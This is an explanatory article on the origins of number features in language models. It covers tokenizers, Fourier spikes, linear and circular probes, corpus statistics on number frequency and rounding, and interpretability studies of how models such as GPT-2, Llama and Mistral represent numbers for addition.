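# Where the number features inside language models come from

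## Number features and their possible sources

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, which includes many numbers, such as prices, years, page references and football scores. No one gives the model a definition of a number, but after training, researchers can recover a number's size, its digits, and its remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 from the vectors inside the model. Properties that a model encodes in its vectors are called features, and the properties listed here are number features.

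Most research has described these features and how models use them in arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Convergent Evolution* that earlier studies left open where the features come from. They might come from how often people write each number, the words around it, or the use of base ten. They might also come from engineers' choices about how to split text into tokens and what kind of network to train.

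### From text to vectors

Language models are trained to predict the next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually followed slightly more likely, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Representing numbers well is not part of the training goal, so a number feature arises because it helps prediction or as a by-product of training.

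The tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so 347 is one token, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit and splits 347 into 3, 4 and 7. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, chose Mistral to compare with Llama because of this difference. Developers still use different designs. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that the Llama family moved from single digits to blocks of up to three, while *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still splits numbers into single digits.

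For each token the model holds a learned vector, the token embedding. Write e(347) for the embedding of 347. It is a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the models that Fu and colleagues trained), and it is the same wherever 347 appears. The layers of the network then add to it. In the notation of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the vector after layer l is

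h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a later layer is called a hidden state. Unlike the embedding, it depends on context, so 347 can have one hidden state in "page 347" and another in "347 dollars". A number that is split into several tokens has no embedding of its own, so researchers usually read the hidden state at its last token.

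### Three ways to store 347

The simplest scheme is a magnitude feature, a direction or curve in the model's vectors along which numbers lie in order of size. The spacing can be even, so that 346 and 347 are as far apart as 3 and 4. With log compression, the spacing follows ratios, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, and the step from 346 to 347 is about a hundred times smaller than the step from 3 to 4. Researchers have reported both kinds of spacing. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that these findings are compatible, which is plausible because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch.

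A line is a poor place to keep remainders. The residue of n, written n mod T, is what remains when T divides n: 347 mod 2 is 1, 347 mod 5 is 2, and 347 mod 10 is 7, the last digit. Residues repeat, and a circle suits them better. For a period T, place the number n at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

Each step from n to n + 1 turns the point by one T-th of a circle, and after T steps it is back where it began. These are the positions of 347:

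| Period T | 347 mod T | Angle | cos | sin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | −0.98 | 0.19 |

A periodic feature, or Fourier feature, is a component of a number's vector that repeats every T numbers. These features place numbers on a circle, so 7, 17 and 347 share a point when the period is 10. Circles make addition easy because adding a number becomes a rotation.

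Lines and circles can sit side by side in one vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the hidden state of a number a as a fixed matrix applied to the list

[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the shape a generalized helix. They took 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in their measurements. For 100 they relied partly on the assumption that the number system is base ten, so that period is weaker evidence of what the model learned on its own.

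In the remaining scheme, Levy and Geva give each digit t of a number its own circle of ten points, at (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)). The number 347 then has positions at 108° for the 3, 144° for the 4 and 252° for the 7. For the last digit, this is the same as the circle of period 10. For the tens digit, it differs from the circle of period 100, because all the numbers from 340 to 349 share one tens position, whereas on the circle of period 100 each number is 3.6° past the one before. Levy and Geva suggest a reason why a model might store digits separately. If numbers lie on a line, an error of 1% turns 120 into 121, but the same error is too small to change a digit stored separately. They do not claim that the digit code is the only one present.

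### Spikes, probes and kappa

To look for periodic features without guessing the period, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform. Arrange the embeddings in numerical order, e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on, and follow a single coordinate along the list. The transform measures how much of its rise and fall matches a wave of a given period. It multiplies the coordinate by the wave and adds up the products. If the coordinate repeats in step with the wave, the products reinforce one another, and otherwise they mostly cancel. For N numbers and a frequency ν (one divided by the period), Fu and colleagues write

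F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summing over n = 0, …, N−1

The power at ν is the sum of the squared magnitudes of F(ν) over all coordinates. For example, if one coordinate is 1 for odd numbers and −1 for even numbers from 0 to 999, all 1,000 units of its power fall at period 2.

A Fourier spike at period T is a visible peak in power at frequency 1/T compared with neighbouring frequencies. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so identifying a spike takes some judgement. One feature can also cause several spikes. Anything that depends only on a number's last digit is a mixture of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. This explains the odd-looking peak at 2.5 that Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in GPT-2-XL, alongside peaks at 2, 5 and 10, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*.

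A more demanding test uses a linear probe, a simple linear classifier or regression trained to read a property off a model's vectors. To read the last digit, the probe computes ten weighted sums of the coordinates of e(n), one for each possible digit, and picks the digit with the largest sum. Researchers then score it on numbers held out from training. They restrict the probe to weighted sums because a more powerful classifier might work out the remainder itself from some other code.

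An embedding has mod-T separability if a linear probe can read n mod T from it. Fu and colleagues call the emergence of this property "geometric convergence". A circle of period 10 has the property for T = 10, since a straight cut can separate any one of the ten points from the rest. A line lacks it because a linear classifier can divide the line into at most one interval per class, and the last digits cycle through 0 to 9 repeatedly within each interval. The best possible accuracy on a line for the numbers 0 to 999 is 10.9%, by an argument in Fu and colleagues' proof, compared with 10% for guessing. A spike doesn't guarantee separability either, because other variation in the vectors can obscure the wave.

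Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across periods, as guessing scores 50% for T = 2 and only 10% for T = 10. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. When the T classes are equally large,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa is 0 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1, or 100%, for one that is always right. A probe with 55% accuracy has a kappa of 10% when telling odd from even and 50% when identifying the last digit. Kappa is negative when a probe does worse than guessing.

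### Where the features could come from

Number frequency is how often each number occurs in the training text, regardless of context. Small numbers are more common than large ones, and a simple model of the decline is count(n) proportional to n^(−a), where a is the decay exponent. If a is 1, 694 appears half as often as 347, and if a is 2, it appears a quarter as often. Round numbers are more common than this model predicts. A frequent token gets more training than a rare one, so frequency alone could affect the vectors.

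Co-occurrence refers to which words and numbers appear near one another. For example, 347 might appear near 340 in a page range, or next to a name in a street address. If numbers with the same last digit tend to appear in similar contexts, a model that learns to predict those contexts may learn similar vectors for them.

Notation is another possible source. People mostly write numbers in base ten, they round, and they choose between digits and words. Base ten makes some remainders much easier to see than others. The last digit of 347 gives its remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, but the remainder on division by 3 depends on all the digits. In base 15 the same number is written 182, and its last digit gives the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. Notation also affects how often numbers appear. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites work from the 1990s on human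 language which found that round numbers are disproportionately frequent, and that the base determines which numbers people use as reference points.

The tokenizer could matter because it fixes the units for which the model learns vectors. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, merges it into a new token and repeats. Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts* that this method tokenizes numbers erratically. GPT-3's tokenizer has tokens for nearly all three-digit multiples of ten, but 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. The later tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts every long number into blocks of three digits from the left, so 1347 becomes 134 and 7 rather than 1 and 347.

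Two networks may also learn different things from the same tokens if their architectures or optimizers differ. In a transformer, the usual design today, each position can draw directly on earlier ones through attention, while an LSTM, an older design, passes a running summary from token to token. The optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes, can also favour some solutions over others.

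The last possible source is arithmetic. If the training data includes sums, the model may learn to represent numbers in a way that makes sums easy, whatever the rest of the text looks like.

The training data and the way humans present numbers can't be cleanly separated as sources of number features, because a model has access to human habits only through what people wrote and what engineers built. The habit of rounding reaches it as a higher count for 350 than for 347, and base ten reaches it as strings of digits. Some of the habit also arrives through the tokenizer, since a block of three digits presupposes decimal notation and byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from the frequencies of text. Levy and Geva presume that models use base ten "because of the bias in the model's training data". This is probably right, but frequency, co-occurrence and notation would all fit that description.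 It would be more useful to find out which features change when a single property of the text or the training set-up is changed. The answer may be different for the number line and the last digit.

### What kind of evidence can separate them

Showing that a model uses a feature does not show where the feature came from. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, insert their fitted helix into a running model and check whether it restores the right sum. This test gives good evidence about how the model adds, but it does not explain where the helix came from.

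The easiest evidence to get about where number features come from is a comparison across models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number embeddings are highly consistent across different language models, with a wave-like pattern in each. But these models have a lot in common, including training on large amounts of human text in base ten, so their similarity doesn't identify the cause. Differences between models, such as in their tokenizers, are more informative. Levy and Geva's probes recovered all the digits of a number with an average accuracy of 0.91 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B, which suggests that a model does not need single-digit tokens to develop a digit code. However, this is a correlation across only two models, which differ in many ways besides their tokenizers.

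A stronger test is to train without human text. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on addition mod 113, where sums wrap round to 0 on reaching 113. Each of the 113 numbers was a separate symbol with no digits, and the network trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It still placed the numbers on circles, so training on arithmetic alone can produce periodic features. But the network relied on five frequencies with periods of about 2.2, 2.7, 2.8, 3.2 and 8.1, none of them 2, 5 or 10.

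Ordinary addition gave a different result. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on sums of numbers up to 260 and found no Fourier features in its embeddings. Its accuracy was 94.44%. The version first trained on general text had the features and reached 99.74%. Something in the earlier training evidently matters, but we can't identify it from this comparison because general text supplies the counts, the contexts and the notation all at once.

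Retraining on altered text separates the effects of different properties of the text. Experimenters change one property, train a new model from scratch with the same architecture, optimizer and tokenizer, and measure its features. In one version, Fu and colleagues replace every number token with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies. Any feature that still appears requires only those frequencies, whereas a feature that disappears depended on context. In another version, they replace the numbers in each passage with a sequence of numbers from elsewhere in the collection, which preserves the order among the numbers but removes their relation to the surrounding words.

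This is the most direct evidence available on causes, but every alteration requires a full training run, and Fu and colleagues used models of about 300 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Their altered texts also all use base 10, so to test the effect of the base, they had to train models on sums in bases 10, 15 and 16 instead of natural text.

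## How people write numbers: counts of text from 1938 onwards

Number frequency is the easiest of the possible sources to study on its own, because it takes only a body of text and a way of counting. Physicists, psychologists and linguists were counting numbers in text long before language models existed. They confirmed that people favour small numbers and round ones, and found that some numbers are common for special reasons, such as being a recent year. These three patterns need separating because each would affect a model differently. A steady decline in frequency with size might shape a magnitude feature, but frequency could produce spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 only if people favour certain last digits.

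### Leading digits and Benford's law

The oldest result concerns first digits. As Phillips, in *Simon Newcomb and "Natural Numbers" (Benford's Law)*, recounts, the astronomer Simon Newcomb published a law for them in 1881, with a rough proof, and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it. Benford (1938), in *The law of anomalous numbers*, began with the observation that the first pages of logarithm tables show more wear than the last, which suggests that people look up numbers beginning with 1 more often than numbers beginning with 9. He compiled some 20,000 first digits from sources as different as river areas, atomic weights and *Reader's Digest*. The share of numbers beginning with the digit d was close to

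P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of numbers, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in 4.6%. Prime Pages' *Benford's law* notes that a 1979 paper questioned part of Benford's data, but the law fits many other collections.

The shortest of several explanations for Benford's percentages assumes that a number's frequency is inversely proportional to its size, a decay exponent of 1. The ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 then have equal totals, and the first digits within each range follow Benford's percentages. Other exponents give different percentages. With an exponent of 2, about 56% of numbers would begin with 1 and about 1% with 9. The derivation therefore leaves most of the puzzle unsolved, because it doesn't explain why the exponent should be 1.

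Another argument is that a law of first digits that holds for all data shouldn't depend on units, so it should hold equally for stock prices in dollars and in yen. Doubling every number turns those that begin with 1 into numbers that begin with 2 or 3, so the share of 1s must equal the combined share of 2s and 3s. Benford's figures satisfy this condition (30.1% = 17.6% + 12.5%), and only a logarithmic law satisfies the equivalent condition for every multiplier. This shows what form a universal law would take, but not that one exists. It is also doubtful that the argument applies to written numbers, since people pick units that keep numbers small and often round again after converting.

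Growth at a steady percentage also produces Benford's law. A town growing by 5% a year takes about 14 years to go from 1,000 people to 2,000, but only about two to go from 9,000 to 10,000, so a census will more often record a population starting with 1 than with 9. Mathematicians have also reached the same figures without data. According to Prime Pages, Cohen proved in 1976 that if a certain general way of measuring the density of sets of integers gives any density for the integers with a given leading digit, it must be the one in Benford's law.

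The best explanation for why numbers in ordinary text tend to follow Benford's law is probably that the text mixes numbers from many sources. A newspaper, for example, contains prices, populations and scores. Theodore Hill proved in 1995 that if numbers are drawn from many distributions chosen at random, the pooled numbers approach Benford's law even if no single distribution follows it. Phillips calls this proof sound and complete. According to David Darling's *Benford's law*, an online reference entry, the fit improves as the sample becomes larger and more varied.

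None of these explanations depends on base ten. In base 15 the formula becomes log₁₅(1 + 1/d), and 1 would be the first digit about 26% of the time. The law also implies almost nothing about last digits, because it predicts that later digits are close to uniform. The third digit, for example, is 0 in 10.2% of numbers and 9 in 9.8%. Benford's law might therefore help to explain how a model encodes size or a leading digit, but not why it encodes n mod 10.

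### How fast the counts fall

In *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, Dehaene and Mehler (1992) counted whole numbers instead of first digits. Across seven languages, they found that larger numbers were generally less frequent, with local peaks at reference numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. Their English corpus had only about a million words.

Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, repeated the count on Google's database of digitised books, for the numbers 1 to 99 in English, French, German, Italian, Spanish and Russian. They averaged over the years 1950 to 2000 and subtracted uses of a number word inside a longer one, such as "twenty" in "twenty-two", so that each count reflected a quantity and not just a word. In English, frequency fell with a slope of −2.05 on logarithmic scales, a decay exponent of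 about 2. The profiles of any two languages correlated at 0.97 or higher, and numbers written in digits gave nearly the same profile as words. Pajot and colleagues take this as support for a universal law, although all six languages are European and have mainly decimal number words.

The decline is shallower on the web. For *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira looked up how many pages Google reported in December 2004 for each number from 1 to 100,000. No single power law fitted the results. The exponent was 1.3 for numbers that don't end in 0, averaged over windows of 50, and 0.5 for powers of ten, which they followed up to 10¹¹. The ratio of page counts between powers of ten and nearby numbers that don't end in 0 therefore grows about sixfold with each extra digit. These exponents are probably too low as estimates of how often people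 write each number, because a page that contains 7 fifty times counts only once.

The most thorough count is by Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*. They searched the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of speech and writing collected from 1991 to 1994, and found 1,739,343 numbers between 0 and a billion. The number 1 made up 18.1% of the whole numbers, 2 made up 10.8% and 3 made up 5.9%. Their regression over all numbers up to a million, which controls for roundness, implies an exponent of about 1.6.

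So the exponent depends on the range, the method and the text. A model's exponent is that of its own training text, which later researchers fitted directly. At least for English, these counts rule out the 1/n assumption behind the short derivation of Benford's law. Under that assumption, every tenfold range would contain the same number of occurrences. In the written part of the British National Corpus, the range from 1 to 9 has 731,772, while the five ranges from 10 to 999,999 have 811,536 combined. This does not refute Benford, whose own claim was about numbers with four or more digits.

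In the same written texts, two thirds of the numbers from 1 to 9 appear as words, whereas 93% of those from 10 to 999,999 appear as digits. From a million upwards, mixtures such as "8 million" are the most common form. As a result, single-digit numbers account for 47% of all written numbers but only about 24% of those written purely in digits. Counts of all written numbers therefore overstate how often the token for the digit 3 appears in a language model's training text, because people usually write that number as a word.

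Why the counts fall is disputed. Dehaene and Mehler considered sampling artefacts, regularities of notation, biases in the environment and limits on how the mind represents numbers, and favoured the last. Others hold that people simply need small numbers more often, as groups of three are more common than groups of 27. Pajot and colleagues object that the "need" account assumes the 1/n² curve instead of explaining it. In their own model, people build every number from 1 by addition and multiplication, and a number's frequency is the largest value that any construction gives:

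f(n) = the maximum of f(i) · f(j) · c₊ over i + j = n, and f(i) · f(j) · cₓ over i × j = n

Here c₊ and cₓ are the penalties for addition and multiplication. With addition alone, frequency would shrink by a constant factor at every step, far too quickly. Multiplication reaches larger numbers in fewer steps, which brings the curve close to 1/n². With three fitted parameters, the model explains 83% of the variance in English log frequencies, only slightly more than the 82% explained by a plain power law.

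### Round numbers

In the British National Corpus, 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. The ratio between a round number and the number after it grows with size. 100 is about 35 times as common as 101, 1,000 is about 130 times as common as 1,001, and a million is about 530 times as common as a million and one. *Rounding and magnitude*, by Winter, Woodin and Lorson, reports a similar trend in the objects being counted. A jigsaw puzzle sold as having 1,000 pieces may contain 1,024, while one sold as having 50 usually has exactly 50.

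Roundness is a matter of degree. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On round numbers*, studied Dutch, English, German and French texts, including 40 million words of *The Times*, and traced roundness to four arithmetical properties. A number has 10-ness if it is a single digit times a power of ten, like 300. It has 2-ness, 2½-ness or 5-ness if it is 2, 2½ or 5 times such a number. So 200 has all four properties, 300 has only 10-ness and 5-ness, and 310 has none. They attribute the pattern to a liking for base numbers and for doubling and halving.

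Woodin and colleagues tested how much each property matters after controlling for a number's size. 10-ness had the largest effect, followed by 2½-ness, 5-ness and 2-ness. Even without these properties, being a multiple of ten raised the expected count almost twelvefold, but being a multiple of five added only about 6%, an estimate compatible with zero. Pajot and colleagues found that below 100, divisibility by 5 roughly tripled a number's frequency in English, and divisibility by 10 multiplied it by a further 4.5. The two results can both be right, because people often write 15 or 35 but have little reason to prefer 70,515 to 70,516, and large numbers dominate Woodin and colleagues' regression, which runs to a million. Neither study settles how strong the preference for multiples of five is among the numbers 0 to 999, which have single tokens in many models.

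Most of these peaks depend on base ten. In base 15, for example, people would write 100 as 6A, and it would not stand out. Katzir and Ariel (2026) note in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* that what counts as round varies between languages. But a smaller part of the pattern seems to come from the numbers themselves. Pajot and colleagues found that divisibility by 3 raised frequency by about 35% and divisibility by 2 by about 30%, while divisibility by 7 had no effect. In all six languages, 24 is more common than 26, and 36 is more common than 34, though 24 and 36 together use the same component words as 26 and 34. Dozens and the 24-hour day must account for some of this, but the effects of 2 and 3 remained when the researchers left out all multiples of 5 and 12.

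The obvious reason for the excess of round numbers is approximation. When Pajot and colleagues compared "about n" with "exactly n", multiples of five were 1.5 times as frequent after "about". They also noticed that numbers ending in 1 are rarer than those ending in 3, which makes sense if people often turn 21 into 20 but less often do this to 23. To capture this, they added a rule to their model by which a writer replaces n with a nearby multiple of ten, m, with probability

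κ · exp(−½ · ((ln n − ln m) / 0.15)²)

where κ sets how often people approximate. Because the rule works with ratios, 85 becomes 80 almost as readily as 81 does, but 25 becomes 20 only about a third as readily as 21 does. With this one extra parameter the model explains 96% of the variance, so rounding does much more to improve the fit than the theory of how people construct numbers.

Round numbers are common partly because people approximate, and partly because they sell things in packs of ten and celebrate fiftieth anniversaries. Counts alone can't separate these uses, but the uses occur in different contexts, and a language model is trained on contexts. A word like "about" makes a final 0 or 5 more likely, and "exactly" makes a final 1 or 9 more likely. A model therefore learns the habit of rounding from the words that appear near a number as well as from the number's frequency. Tables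 of counts also omit the order in which numbers appear together. *Spatial structure in the cultural ecosystem of number* found that smaller numbers tend to come before larger ones in English phrases.

### Years, telephone numbers and clock times

Numbers that name recent years are common for reasons unrelated to size or roundness. When Dorogovtsev and colleagues took their measurements, the number 2004 appeared on about 3 billion of the 8 billion pages Google covered, more pages than the number 0. Counts for earlier years fell off as a power of their distance from 2005, with an exponent of 1.2, and future years were much rarer than past ones. In the British National Corpus, finished in 1994, the ten numbers furthest above the regression's prediction all lie between 1984 and 1993.

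Other exceptions, such as 999 (a British emergency number), 80486 (a microprocessor) and 747 (an aircraft), are names more than quantities. But when Woodin and Winter classified 3,600 numbers by use in *Numbers in context*, 83.4% were counts or measurements, 11.8% were positions in a sequence and 4.8% were labels. A few peaks are accidents of how the text was collected. Numbers from about 36,000 to 40,000 are oddly common in the British National Corpus because it includes a news archive that cites its own page numbers. Training collections could easily contain similar accidents on a larger scale.

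Woodin and colleagues undercount clock times and prices because they removed times such as 06:00, along with 6,016 phrases like "twelve fifty" that could be a price, a time or a year. Training text for language models normally includes these expressions. Clock times follow base 60, in which 15 and 30 are round because they are a quarter and a half of 60. Clock times therefore raise the frequency of multiples of five the most, which adds somewhat to the base-ten preference for them.

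Years form a hump in the counts rather than a repeating pattern of this kind. The tokenizer determines which tokens' counts show the hump. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, splits 1994 into 199 and 4, so every year of the 1990s adds to the count of 199.

### What rounding does to the spectrum

To see what periodic pattern these habits create, suppose a text contains each number from 0 to 999 once, except that multiples of ten appear five times each. We can then apply the discrete Fourier transform to the list of counts, as researchers do with embeddings.

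The counts consist of a constant 1 plus an extra 4 at each of the 100 multiples of ten. The constant cancels at every non-zero frequency. A wave with frequency 0.1 has the same value at 0, 10, 20 and so on, so the extras add up to 4 × 100 = 400, and the power is (400/√1000)² = 160. The waves with frequencies 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9 also repeat every ten numbers, so each has a power of 160 too. At all the other non-zero frequencies of the transform (the multiples of 1/1000), the extras cancel and the power is zero.

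Frequencies above 0.5 mirror those below it, so the spikes are at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Rounding to tens alone produces all of them, so spikes at periods 2 and 5 in the counts are not evidence that people prefer even numbers or multiples of 5.

If numbers ending in 5 now appear three times instead of once, the effect depends on the frequency. At frequency 0.1, they are half a turn away from numbers ending in 0, so their extra count is subtracted from that of the tens. The total is 400 − 200, and the power drops to 40. At frequency 0.2, the two sets coincide, so the total is 400 + 200 and the power rises to 360. One more occurrence of every even number adds 500 to the total at frequency 0.5 and nothing at the other frequencies.

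| Counts | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 3⅓ | Period 2.5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens five times | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Tens five times, fives three times | 40 | 360 | 40 | 360 | 40 |
| Tens five times, plus one for every even number | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 810 |
| All three habits | 40 | 360 | 40 | 360 | 490 |

If numbers ending in 5 became as common as multiples of 10, the spikes at periods 10, 3⅓ and 2 would vanish, leaving only those at 5 and 2.5. Rounding to hundreds has a weak effect by comparison. Adding ten occurrences of each multiple of 100 to the original example gives a power of only 10 at period 100, while the power at period 10 rises from 160 to 250. On its own, a 35% excess of multiples of three would also give a visible spike of about 14 at period 3.

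Real counts also fall as numbers get larger, which adds a lot of power at low frequencies. Fu and colleagues computed the actual spectrum for training text as part of their retraining experiments. But even in the tidy example, spikes in the spectrum of the counts would not be enough for a model to identify the last digit. An embedding that stored only how common each number is would have spikes at periods 10, 5 and 2 in its spectrum, but it would be identical for 341, 343 and 347. A probe could do no better than answer 0 for the common numbers and guess one fixed digit for the rest, which gives an accuracy of 20% and a kappa of 11%.

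## Periodic features found in trained models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers came across periodic number features while working out how networks add. By the end of 2024, they had shown that language models learn these features during pretraining, the initial training on general text. Since 2025, researchers have measured the features more precisely and found them in more models. These findings narrow down the possible sources but don't identify the cause.

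### A network trained only on sums

Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Their network for addition mod 113 soon answered its training sums correctly, but answered unseen sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

By then it was adding by rotation. The embedding placed a and b on circles, at angles of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113 for a few values of k. The later layers combined these into the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The score of each possible answer c was then close to

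score(c) = Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summing over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where the αₖ are fitted weights. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer. A single circle would work in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 99.8% as much as the right one, so a little noise would cause errors. With the five circles weighted equally, the best wrong answer scores only about half as much. Nanda and colleagues found that the formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the predictions worse, while deleting all the others improved them.

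Human text is therefore not necessary for periodic features, but this task is circular and has no preferred frequency. Multiplying every number by the same constant mod 113 reshuffles the numbers but keeps every sum true, so a circle with k = 14 is no better than one with k = 35. The frequencies the network learns presumably depend on its random starting weights. The experiment can explain why a network would put numbers on circles, but not why the circles in language models have periods of 2, 5 and 10.

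A network may not learn circles even when they would solve the task, because the training method also matters. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, their networks only memorised the training data.

### GPT-2 and the role of pretraining

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found periodic features in a model trained on human text. They trained GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, further on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260 so that no sum exceeded 520, the largest number with its own token in GPT-2-XL.

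They then converted the hidden state at each layer into a prediction. Between layers 20 and 30, the model was often within 10 of the right answer but rarely exact. Some parts of the network raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all numbers with the same remainder as 108. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers.

The model needs both the short waves, which give the last digit, and the long wave, which gives the approximate size. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 that peak at 108 clearly separate it from 107, but they also peak at 98 and 118. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 is lower at 118, but it is almost flat near its peak, and its value at 107 is only 0.007% lower than at 108.

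To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed waves with periods either above or below about 10.4 from the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Accuracy was 99.74% when nothing was removed.

| Waves removed from | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors were as expected. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

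The number embeddings of several other pretrained models had similar spikes. Zhou and colleagues also found the same periods inside GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with four worked examples instead of training further. They could not inspect GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but every wrong sum from these models was off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence of periodic features, because a mistake in the tens column would also do this.

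The comparison with models trained on sums alone bears on where the features come from. The GPT-2-XL trained this way had no spikes, and its wrong answers were all within 2 of the right one, so it had learned size but not residues. A smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then gave the small model the embeddings from its pretrained version, froze them, and trained all the other weights from random values. Accuracy rose to 100% in each of five runs.

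So pretraining had added something to the embeddings that training on sums alone had not. The tokenizer and architecture were the same with and without pretraining, so they are not sufficient to produce the features. But the transplant doesn't prove that the periodic part of the embeddings helped, because the embeddings also encode size and anything else the model had learned about numbers. It also doesn't show which property of general text was responsible. It could even be arithmetic, because web text contains sums.

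It is also not very surprising that the models trained from scratch failed to develop periodic features. Each number up to 520 was a single token, so nothing in the training data showed that 347 ends in 7, and ordinary sums don't wrap around. In principle, a model could solve the task by representing the numbers along a line. GPT-2-XL also made only 500 passes through the data, whereas the network of Nanda and colleagues needed thousands. Longer training or stronger weight decay might have produced some periodic features. Fu and colleagues have since trained models on addition from scratch, using several number bases.

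### Lines, digits and helices

While Zhou and colleagues were describing periodic features, other researchers were describing linear ones. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used linear probes to read the input numbers from a model's hidden states during addition. Adding a vector to those states also changed the model's answers. As Levy and Geva point out, however, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true numbers but were rarely exact, which doesn't explain how a model gets sums exactly right.

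Levy and Geva began with models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had misread a digit. They also asked it to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It was wrong in 6% of cases when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model compared positions on a line, pairs that differ only in the units, such as 121 and 122, should be by far the hardest.

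They then trained circular probes to recover every digit of a number in a given base, using the numbers up to 2,000 and holding out 200 for testing. In both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, average accuracy was above 0.9 in base ten but no higher than about 0.2 in most other bases. Accuracy was higher in base 5, presumably because the last decimal digit determines n mod 5, which is the last digit in base 5. Probes that treated the whole number as one digit in base 2,000 were correct less than 1% of the time.

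The preference for base ten is evidence about where number features come from, because no base is special mathematically. In Llama 3, the token for 347 doesn't show its digits any more than the token for a word shows its letters, so the model has to learn them from how people use the number. Longer numbers may help, because they are split into several tokens, which exposes parts of their decimal notation. Number words might help too. Probes that Levy and Geva trained only on numerals also decoded the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama, with an accuracy of up to 68.6%. However, number words are mostly decimal too, so this result can't separate the effect of written digits from that of base ten in general.

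Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the digit code. They moved a number to the opposite point on one digit's circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and asked the model to add 0. The answer was exactly as predicted in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, versus less than 1% for a comparable change along a line. With the circle change, the answer was at least close in about half of cases. The code therefore has some causal effect, but it is unlikely to be the only one the model uses.

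In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles into a generalized helix. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. To test the helix in GPT-J, they inserted vectors into the model while it worked on a different sum and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer, a vector built from the helix had 86% of the effect of the real hidden state. Circles without the line had 82%, and a polynomial fit had 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. So for addition the circles matter much more than the line. For some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, a generic compression of the hidden state did better than the helix, so the hidden state probably contains structure that the helix misses.

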